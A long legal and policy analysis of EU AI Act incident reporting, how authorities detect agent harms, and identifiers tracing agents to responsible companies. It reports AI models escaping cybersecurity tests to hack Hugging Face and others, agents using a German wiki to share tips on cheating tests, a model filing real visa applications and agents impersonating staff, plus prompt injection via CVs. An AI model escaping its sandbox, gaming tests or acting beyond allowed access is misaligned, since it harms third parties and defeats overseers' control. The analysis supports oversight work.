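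The reporting duty for AI models can cover incidents that Article 73 does not. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. Article 73 would have been of little help because it covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, and OpenAI was testing its own models.

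However, a report about a model does not set a deadline for regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act expressly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents only when they involve high-risk systems. When a model is involved, the Commission decides whether to intervene, and the laboratory proposes what to do.

### Whether Article 73 applies before December 2027

The European Union's amending law postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report, is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the rule that decides which systems are high-risk does not yet apply.

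Commentators differ on when the reporting duty starts. Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 applies from August 2026 and that the high-risk requirements apply from the later dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons, describing the political agreement before it became law, counts incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay.

One can reasonably argue that providers must report now. Annex III lists recruitment, whether or not the classification rule applies yet. Lawmakers could have postponed Article 73 along with the rest, but they added a paragraph that refers to it without giving a later date.

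But the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2), as the European Union's amending law rewrote it, supports the opposite conclusion. Any recruitment agent that harms someone before 2 December 2027 must already be on the market before that date, so it falls within the exemption. A change of design can end the exemption only from that date onwards.

Read literally, Article 111(2) would also exempt these systems from the transparency duties that apply to ordinary chatbots, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. A recital in the amending law suggests that the exemption covers only the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 is one of those rules, so on either reading providers have nothing to report under it before 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, or before 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A court could disagree, so a provider with a serious case may prefer to report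 voluntarily.

The table shows what the companies in the recruitment case would have to report, assuming that the agent discriminated in Poland and France and that CVs leaked. The last column assumes a new agent that first went on sale in 2028.

| Company | Harm in December 2026 | Harm in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian provider | No report under Article 73 | Reports to the Polish and French authorities, probably within two days |
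| Spanish deployer | Data breach report under the GDPR, normally within 72 hours | The same, plus notice to the provider and then to market surveillance authorities |
| US laboratory | Report to the AI Office if its model has systemic risk and contributed to a serious incident | The same |
| Toolmaker in Singapore | None under the AI Act; its contract may require it to tell its customer | The same |

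The exemption also continues after December 2027. If the Canadian firm first sold the agent in 2026 and never significantly changes the agent's design, it still won't have to report discrimination in 2029. Most agents will probably change enough within a few years to lose the exemption, but the reporting duty gives providers another reason to decide that a change isn't significant.

### How the duty fits agents

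The two-day deadline for reporting a widespread infringement doesn't start until someone is aware of the incident. Suppose the Canadian firm sells its agent to 300 employers in twelve countries, and at each of them the agent wrongly rejects one older applicant a month because of age. The agent discriminates against 300 people a month, but no single employer is likely to notice, and only the provider can compare all its customers. If the provider finds the pattern, it has to tell twelve authorities, each of which may receive a report about roughly 25 people. The Commission should receive notifications from all twelve, so it is the obvious body to put the pattern together.

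The duty covers people who have never dealt with the deployer, because Article 3(49) doesn't require the victim to be a user or customer. CVs often name referees, for example. If the leak exposes a former manager's phone number and her candid opinion of an applicant, she is a victim too, even if she has never heard of the staffing company. But she doesn't know that an agent had her data, so she is unlikely to complain to the company that used it.

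The largest gap in reporting concerns agents that aren't high-risk. Suppose a coding agent deletes a warehouse company's order database and its backups, and the company can't deliver anything for two weeks. The damage may well be "serious harm to property", but Article 73 doesn't apply because writing code isn't a listed high-risk use. If the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the laboratory may have to report the incident, but only if it learns of the incident and the model contributed. With a smaller model, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to report it. Most customer service, marketing and research agents are in the same position. The Commission's draft classification guidelines would extend the duty to some additional general assistants, but only those whose providers don't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

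The severity of the harm would be a better test for reporting than the agent's intended purpose, because once harm has happened, the authority no longer has to predict from the provider's documents how dangerous the agent might be. Extending Article 73 to any agent that causes death, serious disruption of infrastructure or serious damage to property would add few reports if authorities kept the threshold high. This extension would still leave out many cases of discrimination, which would require a broader duty.

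Proving the cause is another problem, even for high-risk agents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent incident as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, and note that the conditions that led to it may never have existed during testing. Article 73 allows some uncertainty by accepting a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The final deadline runs from awareness of a "serious incident", but by definition an incident is serious only if the system led to the harm. A provider that avoids looking into complaints can therefore say it was never aware of a serious incident.

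Nannini and colleagues stress that providers must have procedures to detect incidents and assess their causes, which should make such willful ignorance harder to defend. A simpler remedy would be to apply the standard for deaths to all serious harm, so that providers must report as soon as they suspect the agent caused the harm, even if they have yet to reconstruct how. Authorities would receive more false alarms, but early reports would give them a chance to request records before they disappear.

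An agent incident also has to be described in more detail than a single wrong output. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that reports on security incidents cover the agent's memory and who accessed it, its tools, and its actual and potential level of autonomy. In the recruitment case, such a report would show when the staffing company connected the document reader from Singapore. These reports also create risks, because they can contain personal data and business secrets. The experts also warned that attackers might target the reporting systems.

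### Reporting to the provider first

From December 2027, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider before it tells the market surveillance authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt agents, points to this sequence in Article 26(5). The sequence makes some sense because the provider knows the system best, may be able to fix it for every customer, and can rule out simple misunderstandings before they reach an official.

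Deployers could instead tell the provider and the authority at the same time. Article 26(5) already requires deployers to tell the authority, so the change would affect only the timing. This answers the usual objection, that authorities would receive more reports from companies that don't understand the technology. The change would matter most when the provider is abroad and has an interest in blaming the customer's settings. It would also give the authority an account that the provider hadn't had the chance to influence. The staffing company could send a few lines and leave the technical explanation to the Canadian firm.

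But simultaneous notice would achieve little if the authority could ignore it. The seven-day deadline in Article 73 runs from the provider's report, and a deployer's notice doesn't clearly trigger it. *The Law of Stop* proposes that when a deployer has credible evidence that an agent may have met a condition for stopping it, the authority should have to evaluate the agent and give a reasoned decision, within a specified period, on whether to correct or restrict it. With both changes, a Spanish deployer could prompt an authority to act before the Canadian firm had accepted that anything was wrong. Authorities might spend their time on weak claims, though, depending on how strictly they interpreted "credible".

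### Overlapping reports

Companies also complain that one event can trigger several reporting duties. Under the GDPR, the staffing company normally has 72 hours to report the leaked CVs to the data protection authority. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health and cloud services, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations. Banks and medical device makers have further duties under sector-specific laws.

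Suppose that in 2028 an attacker hides instructions in a CV and makes the recruitment agent leak other applicants' data. The staffing company might have to notify a data protection authority, the Canadian firm and at least one market surveillance authority. The Canadian firm might have to file reports under Article 73 in several countries, and another under the Cyber Resilience Act if it sells the agent as software that customers install. The US laboratory might have to report to the AI Office. Each company would work to different deadlines and write for officials who want different details, while its engineers were still trying to stop the leak.

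Under Article 73, if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, the provider has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. But the Act doesn't list which duties are equivalent, so a provider can't be sure when it may leave out a report. When the European Commission published its draft guidance, it asked companies for examples of overlapping reporting duties (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

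The objection is a good argument for a shared form and one place to submit it, but a much weaker one for dropping the AI report. A GDPR notice will list which CVs leaked and how many people were affected, but it may not include the reason the agent sent them to Singapore. If the agent discriminates without leaking anything, there is no data breach to report and probably no cybersecurity incident either. The Article 73 report may then be the only one a company has to make about the rejected applicants in Poland and France.

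## How authorities find harms that nobody reports to them

A reporting duty works only if a company notices an incident and decides that it must be reported. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organizations' computer systems. The companies, their victims and a few volunteers discovered the break-ins, and nothing suggests that a market surveillance authority found any of them first.

### The break-ins of 2026

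On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had some of their usual safeguards reduced and had escaped from a cybersecurity test to look for the answers to it. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used other people's accounts at four more online services.

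Other laboratories then disclosed their own cases. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its records and announced that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

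Less dramatic cases took longer to become public. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in their tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters covered it.

| Incident | Became public | Who brought it to light |
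|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its models |
| Claude attacks three organizations | Late July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 4 September | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | 11 September | Independent researchers |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live US government website | October | Anthropic |
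| Agents in a test by the firm Trajectory Labs probe the website of Epoch AI, a research group | November | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |

The visa case was an accident. When a practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents in the last case impersonated Epoch AI's staff, and no regulator required either organization to publish anything.

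OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Both accounts may be true, since a confidential notice to the Office would not have reached members of Parliament.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* said a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but wouldn't give the date. Less than two weeks later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported the case. It also quoted the Commission as confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems registry. OpenAI says its agents used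 the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents looked for security flaws to exploit.

### Whether a test falls under market surveillance

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, but OpenAI meant to keep its models in a sealed environment. OpenAI also describes the more capable of the two models as an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so a national authority could hardly have treated it as a product on sale.

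The AI Office has a better case because its powers over general-purpose models come from a different part of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" suggests that this duty also covers what happens inside the laboratory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

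The Next Web, however, reads Article 55 as applying to a model only once it is on the market. On that reading, a company has no duties for a prototype, even if it sells other models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open, and legal experts have doubted that the Act covers prototypes.

The Hugging Face case is easier than it looks because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as a prototype, also took part. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the AI Office does not have to settle how the law applies to prototypes before asking whether OpenAI had managed Sol's risks. The case would be much harder if a prototype had broken out alone. The recruitment agent does not raise this problem because it is already on sale.

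### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers over models took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

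The August requests covered more than the break-ins. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had asked how laboratories stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. She didn't name the recipients. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

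dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks themselves. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

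Both companies have replied, but the Commission has not said what the replies contain. On 6 December it was still assessing them, and Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover.

The AI Office's November questions show how little it could find out on its own. Four months after Hugging Face's announcement, it still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and whether anyone in Europe was affected. Information requests are useful for following up a case, but the Office first has to know whom to ask, and it knew to ask these two companies because both had publicly disclosed incidents.

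### Complaints

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The AI Office has its own complaint tool for matters it alone supervises.

Complaints work best when the harm is visible and the victim knows that an agent caused it. In the recruitment case, the applicant in Kraków received a rejection email but doesn't know who or what wrote it. From December 2027, companies that use listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using one. This will help, but she still won't see how other applicants were treated.

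Even a victim who notices a problem may not realize that an AI agent caused it. A volunteer moderator on DseWiki saw the agents' posts on 2 June and, reasonably, cleaned them up as spam, according to the timeline by the software developer Willison. While the only person watching thought the posts were spam, a complaint about an AI agent was unlikely. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a single week.

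The AI Office has a second channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The Canadian firm could use it to complain that the US laboratory's documentation or security falls short of the Act's requirements, though its dependence on the laboratory may discourage it from doing so.

### Whistleblowers and expert alerts

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but hasn't disclosed. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone. If one of those employees had used the AI Office's confidential reporting tool instead, the Office could have started asking questions before the press did.

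Relying on whistleblowers has two weaknesses. The EU's whistleblower rules take effect through each member state's law, so an engineer in San Francisco can't count on them for protection against dismissal. A small firm is also a poor source of whistleblowers. If five people build the recruitment agent, the Canadian firm will have a good idea who talked, and quite possibly none of them has noticed that the agent discriminates.

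The Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It may do so when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or has become capable enough to be classed as having systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can then decide whether to use its investigative powers.

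An alert would suit a dangerous capability that several experts have noticed in a new model, but not the recruitment agent, because Article 90 covers models and the fault may lie in the Canadian firm's instructions. The panel has no inspectors either, so its members depend on research, their contacts and what companies publish.

### Incident databases

Public databases collect reports of harm from around the world, and officials can search them for free. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face break-in as incident 1604, with 12 linked reports, a named editor and a date of 11 July. Even an authority in a small country can use such a database to learn that an agent sold at home has already caused trouble abroad.

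Both this database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, draw on news coverage, so neither can list an incident before the press reports it. The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, more than three months before the OECD's first entries, which date from 4 September, the day the story broke.

Automation adds errors. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries about the wiki, each with an AI-written summary. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges the case with the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who counted entries to measure a trend would find three incidents in three years, when there were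 two in one summer. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

The larger problem is that databases miss harms that never become news. Thousands of agents taking over a website makes a good story, but an older applicant in Lyon not getting an interview doesn't. Databases are therefore reasonable for spotting spectacular failures but poor for finding routine discrimination. An authority should treat an entry as a reason to look up the original reports, and should not take an empty search result as evidence of safety.

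### Test purchases and online sweeps

Officials posing as a customer could check the recruitment agent for age bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's date of birth, but they would need many pairs to detect infrequent bias. If the agent rejects one older applicant in 100 because of age, officials who submit 100 pairs have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one such rejection (1 − 0.99^100). They need about 300 pairs to raise the chance to 95 percent.

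A single odd result proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Officials would have to run each pair of made-up CVs several times to separate age bias from chance. This is cheap for product testing, since the CVs cost almost nothing and nobody has to rent a laboratory. But someone must already suspect this agent of age bias to run the test.

A sweep is a broad but shallow check in which authorities in several countries look at many websites at about the same time for the same problem. Consumer protection bodies in the EU already do this with online shops. A sweep of agent providers could find companies that advertise their agents for recruitment but exclude that use in their terms of service, or chatbots that don't tell people they are talking to a machine. It would not show how agents behave when customers use them, which is when most of the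 harms in question happen.

### Measuring agents in the wild

Some researchers search the internet for traces that agents leave. They had an unusually good starting point in the wiki case because the site's edit history was public and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

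Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that agents had used between May and July, according to a news report carried by Euronext. One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents had made close to 30 edits (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also describes a find at Vanderbilt University, whose published traffic statistics showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times.

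Within days, these searches did what no authority had done. But nobody knows how many of the matches were people or other software, or how many sites the searches missed. Axios notes that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation and that the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. An authority can use such a list to decide where to look, but it could not base an order on it. The method is also more likely to catch careless agents, because agents that used ordinary names and varied their phrasing would have left far less to find.

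Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up a decoy server that looked vulnerable and waited for attackers. They planted text that a language model would tend to obey and an ordinary attack program would ignore. They also measured how quickly each visitor replied, because models reply faster than people. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight potential AI agents.

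If the method wrongly flagged one in a million ordinary attacks, it would produce about eight false positives, as many cases as the researchers found in total. It would also have missed any agent that ignored the planted text. The study predates today's agents, so it is weak evidence of how common they are now. Authorities could run their own decoys cheaply, but these would catch only agents that attack computers, and the recruitment agent would never visit one.

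Field measurement matters most for agents that their developers can't monitor. Anthropic could search its own records because its models ran on systems it controlled. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no such records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that these agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which freely available models powered a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. This worm changed its strategy as it spread. They also write that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

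### Why harms spread over many countries go unnoticed

Authorities also miss harms because each one sees only the part that occurs in its own country. Suppose that 25 national authorities each receive about 100 complaints a month about recruitment software. The number varies by chance, typically by about 10 (the square root of 100). To avoid investigating chance increases, each authority investigates only when it receives at least 130 complaints in a month. If a faulty new agent then causes 10 extra complaints a month in every country, each authority receives about 110, which is usually too few to trigger an investigation.

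| | One authority | All 25 together |
|---|---|---|
| Usual complaints per month | 100 | 2,500 |
| Typical chance variation | 10 | 50 |
| Extra complaints from the agent | 10 | 250 |
| Extra complaints divided by chance variation | 1 | 5 |
| Number that triggers an investigation | 130 | 2,650 |
| Chance of reaching it in a given month | About 3% | About 97% |

Pooling works because the extra complaints grow in proportion to the number of countries, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Twenty-five countries together have 25 times as many extra complaints as one country, but only five times as much chance variation. Without pooling, at least one of the 25 authorities would still reach 130 complaints in somewhat more than half of all months, but it would investigate what looked like a local problem, with no reason to think that the other 24 countries had it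 too.

A television report about AI in hiring could increase complaints in every country at once, so the pooled total would rise even if no agent were faulty. Authorities could allow for this by comparing the number of complaints about one agent with the numbers for others of the same kind. They would also have to share the raw numbers. The EU's market surveillance database, ICSMS, is mainly for products that an authority has already examined in depth, so a complaint that nobody follows up may never be entered there.

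Someone must also recognize that the complaints concern the same agent. The applicant in Kraków knows the name of the staffing company, and the one in Lyon may know only the employer that turned him down. Neither has heard of the Canadian firm. Unless the authorities can connect both rejections to its agent, they will record them as separate complaints about different companies.

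## Identifiers that link an agent to a responsible party

If each rejection email named the agent that wrote it, the Polish and French authorities could see that their complaints concern the same product. Most AI agents have no label like the one on a phone charger, which gives the manufacturer's name and a model number, so inspectors who find thin insulation know what to recall and whom to contact.

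### An identifier for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each **instance** of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. For the recruitment agent, it might be the run that fills one vacancy for one employer. Chan and colleagues chose instances because two runs of the same system can behave differently, for example when their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

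The ID consists of an identifier and some attributes. In the simplest version, the identifier is a unique string that joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. The email in Kraków might carry `RECRUIT-4:81734` and the one in Lyon `RECRUIT-4:90256`. The system codes match because the same agent wrote both emails, and the instance codes differ because it was filling two vacancies. If the Canadian firm switched to another underlying model, the system code should change.

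An ID's attributes are the facts it contains or links to about the instance or the system. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a system card (a document describing the system and its tests), a database of earlier incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. An ID could also include the user's identity, but they would reserve this for high-stakes settings and perhaps show it only to authorities.

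The company that runs the agent for its users would issue the ID. In the recruitment case, this is the Canadian firm, which is a deployer in Chan and colleagues' terms but the provider under the AI Act. The agent would send its ID with its requests to websites and other software, and a user could see it by hovering over an icon in the chat window. Regulators would usually get it from someone who had dealt with the agent.

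In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates several sub-agents, possibly hosted by different companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. After victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the hosting companies, then use those companies' records to trace the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead trace the calls through IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

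An ID would save authorities in different countries time. If the applicant in Kraków forwarded her email, the Polish authority could look up the system code and find the Canadian firm, and the French authority could do the same. They could then ask the firm about runs 81734 and 90256 instead of demanding everything it has. If all 25 authorities in the earlier example sorted their complaints by system code, they could also pool complaints about the same agent.

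### Model, product, instance and operator

| Identifier | Question it answers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model produced the output? | The US laboratory's model, March version | Which of the many products built on it acted |
| Product | Which agent was it, and who sells it? | The Canadian firm's recruitment agent, version 4 | Which customer was using it |
| Instance | Which run caused the harm? | Run 81734, for a warehouse job in Kraków | Who answers for it, unless the ID also links to a company |
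| Operator | Which company was using the agent? | The Spanish staffing company, by its registration number | Which agent it used, and for what |

An authority needs the product identifier to stop a faulty agent everywhere, and the instance identifier to find out what happened to one applicant. The model identifier narrows the search least, because nearly all of the 30 prominent agents studied in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. But the model identifier becomes important if unrelated products start to fail in the same way.

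Services already give their customers accounts and access codes, but these don't connect an agent's activities across services. If the recruitment agent uses ten services, it may have ten different access codes, and no service can tell that the other nine are dealing with the same agent.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes putting two identifiers on every request. An Agent-ID would identify what acted, and an Owner-ID would identify who is responsible, which must be a person or organization with a legal identity. Servers would refuse any request without an Owner-ID. Further codes would identify the session, the task and each action. This is close to what an investigator would want, but it is one company's proposal, and that version of the draft expired on 22 November 2026. Hood also overstates the legal case for it by claiming that a high-risk action breaches the AI Act if it lacks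 an identifier for its prior evaluation, when the Act requires no such identifier.

### How a website checks who is calling

A code in an email or a web request is easy to copy, so the recipient needs a way to check it. The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes one. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their method uses a private key to create signatures and a public key that can check but not create them.

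Suppose the recruitment agent wants to download CVs from a French job board:

1. The Canadian firm creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign the job board's address, the current time, an expiry time and the web address of the public key. It sends the signature with the request.
3. The job board fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.
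4. The job board records the public key's web address, which it can use to recognize, limit or block the agent in future.
5. A registry or certificate authority confirms that the web address belongs to the Canadian firm, a company with a registration number and an office.

The draft standard covers only the first four steps. A valid signature shows that the signer of a request held a key published at that address, but Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Proof of the key is enough for a job board that wants to block a nuisance, but an authority needs the fifth step because it can send an order only to a person or a company.

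The signature doesn't have to identify an instance either. If the Canadian firm uses one key for all its customers, the job board can't tell run 81734 from run 90256. The draft allows the firm to add a code for each run to the signed details, but nothing requires it to.

By default, the signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains any document the agent sends. The signature could therefore help show that the recruitment agent contacted the document reader in Singapore, but not which CVs it sent. The firm can add a digital fingerprint of the content. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory fingerprint would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise stream.

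### Where the chain can break

If someone steals the private key, their software can pass as the Canadian firm's agent. The firm can remove the public key from its website, but sites that have stored a copy will accept it until they next refresh, and the draft offers no way to warn them. A job board that refreshes once a day could keep accepting the thief's software for up to 24 hours after the firm removes the key, and the firm may take weeks to discover the theft.

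An attacker may not need the key. If the signature covers only the job board's address, anyone who intercepts one request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signing the specific page as well also reduces the risk. Chan and colleagues worry that users will be accused of what someone else did with their ID and may lack the expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

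False registration undermines the fifth step. Anyone can buy a web address and publish a key there, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. A registry that checks only whether the form is complete would soon list shell companies. Checking the form against official company registers is better, but tracing an agent to a genuine company achieves little if the company has no staff or money. In Hood's scheme, the platform that issues the agent's identity vouches for the owner, so authorities would have to decide which platforms to trust.

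Copying an agent can make its identifier unreliable even when nobody has lied. If the Canadian firm lets customers run the agent on their own servers with the firm's private key inside, every copy will sign in the firm's name, including copies that customers have altered. The firm can avoid this by giving each customer a separate key. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding each ID to a particular output, as the existing C2PA standard does for images and other media.

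Sub-agents are probably the hardest problem, because one without an identifier may be impossible to trace. In an earlier paper on making agents visible, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If the recruitment agent starts a sub-agent on the Canadian firm's own system, the firm can record the connection. If it uses one from another company, the connection can be traced only if the agent passes on its ID and the other company stores it. A user can also break the connection by copying text from one session into another.

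A genuine identifier can still point to the wrong culprit. If an attacker hides instructions in a CV and the recruitment agent obeys them, the agent's signatures will all be valid and will lead to the Canadian firm, not the attacker.

### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues examined the public documentation of their 30 agents as it stood on 31 December 2025.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
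|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable software name and IP addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Use a name like that of the Chrome browser and home or local IP addresses | 6 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Some companies may do more than they document, since Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved and only four companies sent substantive comments. But a small test of 12 AI assistants is consistent with their findings. According to Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt*, only four gave websites an honest name. Grok and several Chinese assistants posed as ordinary browsers. Grok's requests came from 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, so an official who relied on IP addresses could easily look for it in the wrong country.

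Companies have a commercial reason to hide their agents, because websites can more easily block agents they can identify. Staufer and colleagues report that Browser Use's maker advertises that the agent browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened the AI company Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that such an assistant works just like a human one. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that website operators "can no longer distinguish" between people, legitimate agents and bots that copy content.

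In March 2026, Google added a "Google-Agent" entry to its published list of programs that fetch pages at a user's request, according to PPC Land's *15 of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. By September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, had taken up Meunier and Major's signature draft. Another IETF draft describes a "Signature Agent Card", a file in which an agent's operator would publish its identity, purpose and keys. Because the operator would write the card, an authority would still have to verify the identity. Both drafts are working documents, and the signature draft expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced.

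The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched an initiative on agent standards in February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month it also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In the consultation, NIST (2026) asked how to identify and audit agents and how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning proof that prevents whoever took an action from later denying it. NIST received more than 600 responses, according to a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Its project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned.

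The EU is working on a European Business Wallet, which could supply the fifth step. The wallet would let a company prove its identity online and exchange official documents across borders. The staffing company could use one to show that its agent's key belongs to the company. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has companies delegate authority to employees and "other authorised natural or legal persons". An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so a company probably could not appoint one as a user of the wallet.

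In *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), the WE BUILD consortium asks the EU to develop a strategy for agents based on business wallets and the similar wallets for citizens. The EU would start with pilots and regulate "only where strictly necessary". Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets* reports that the consortium gives special attention to payments.

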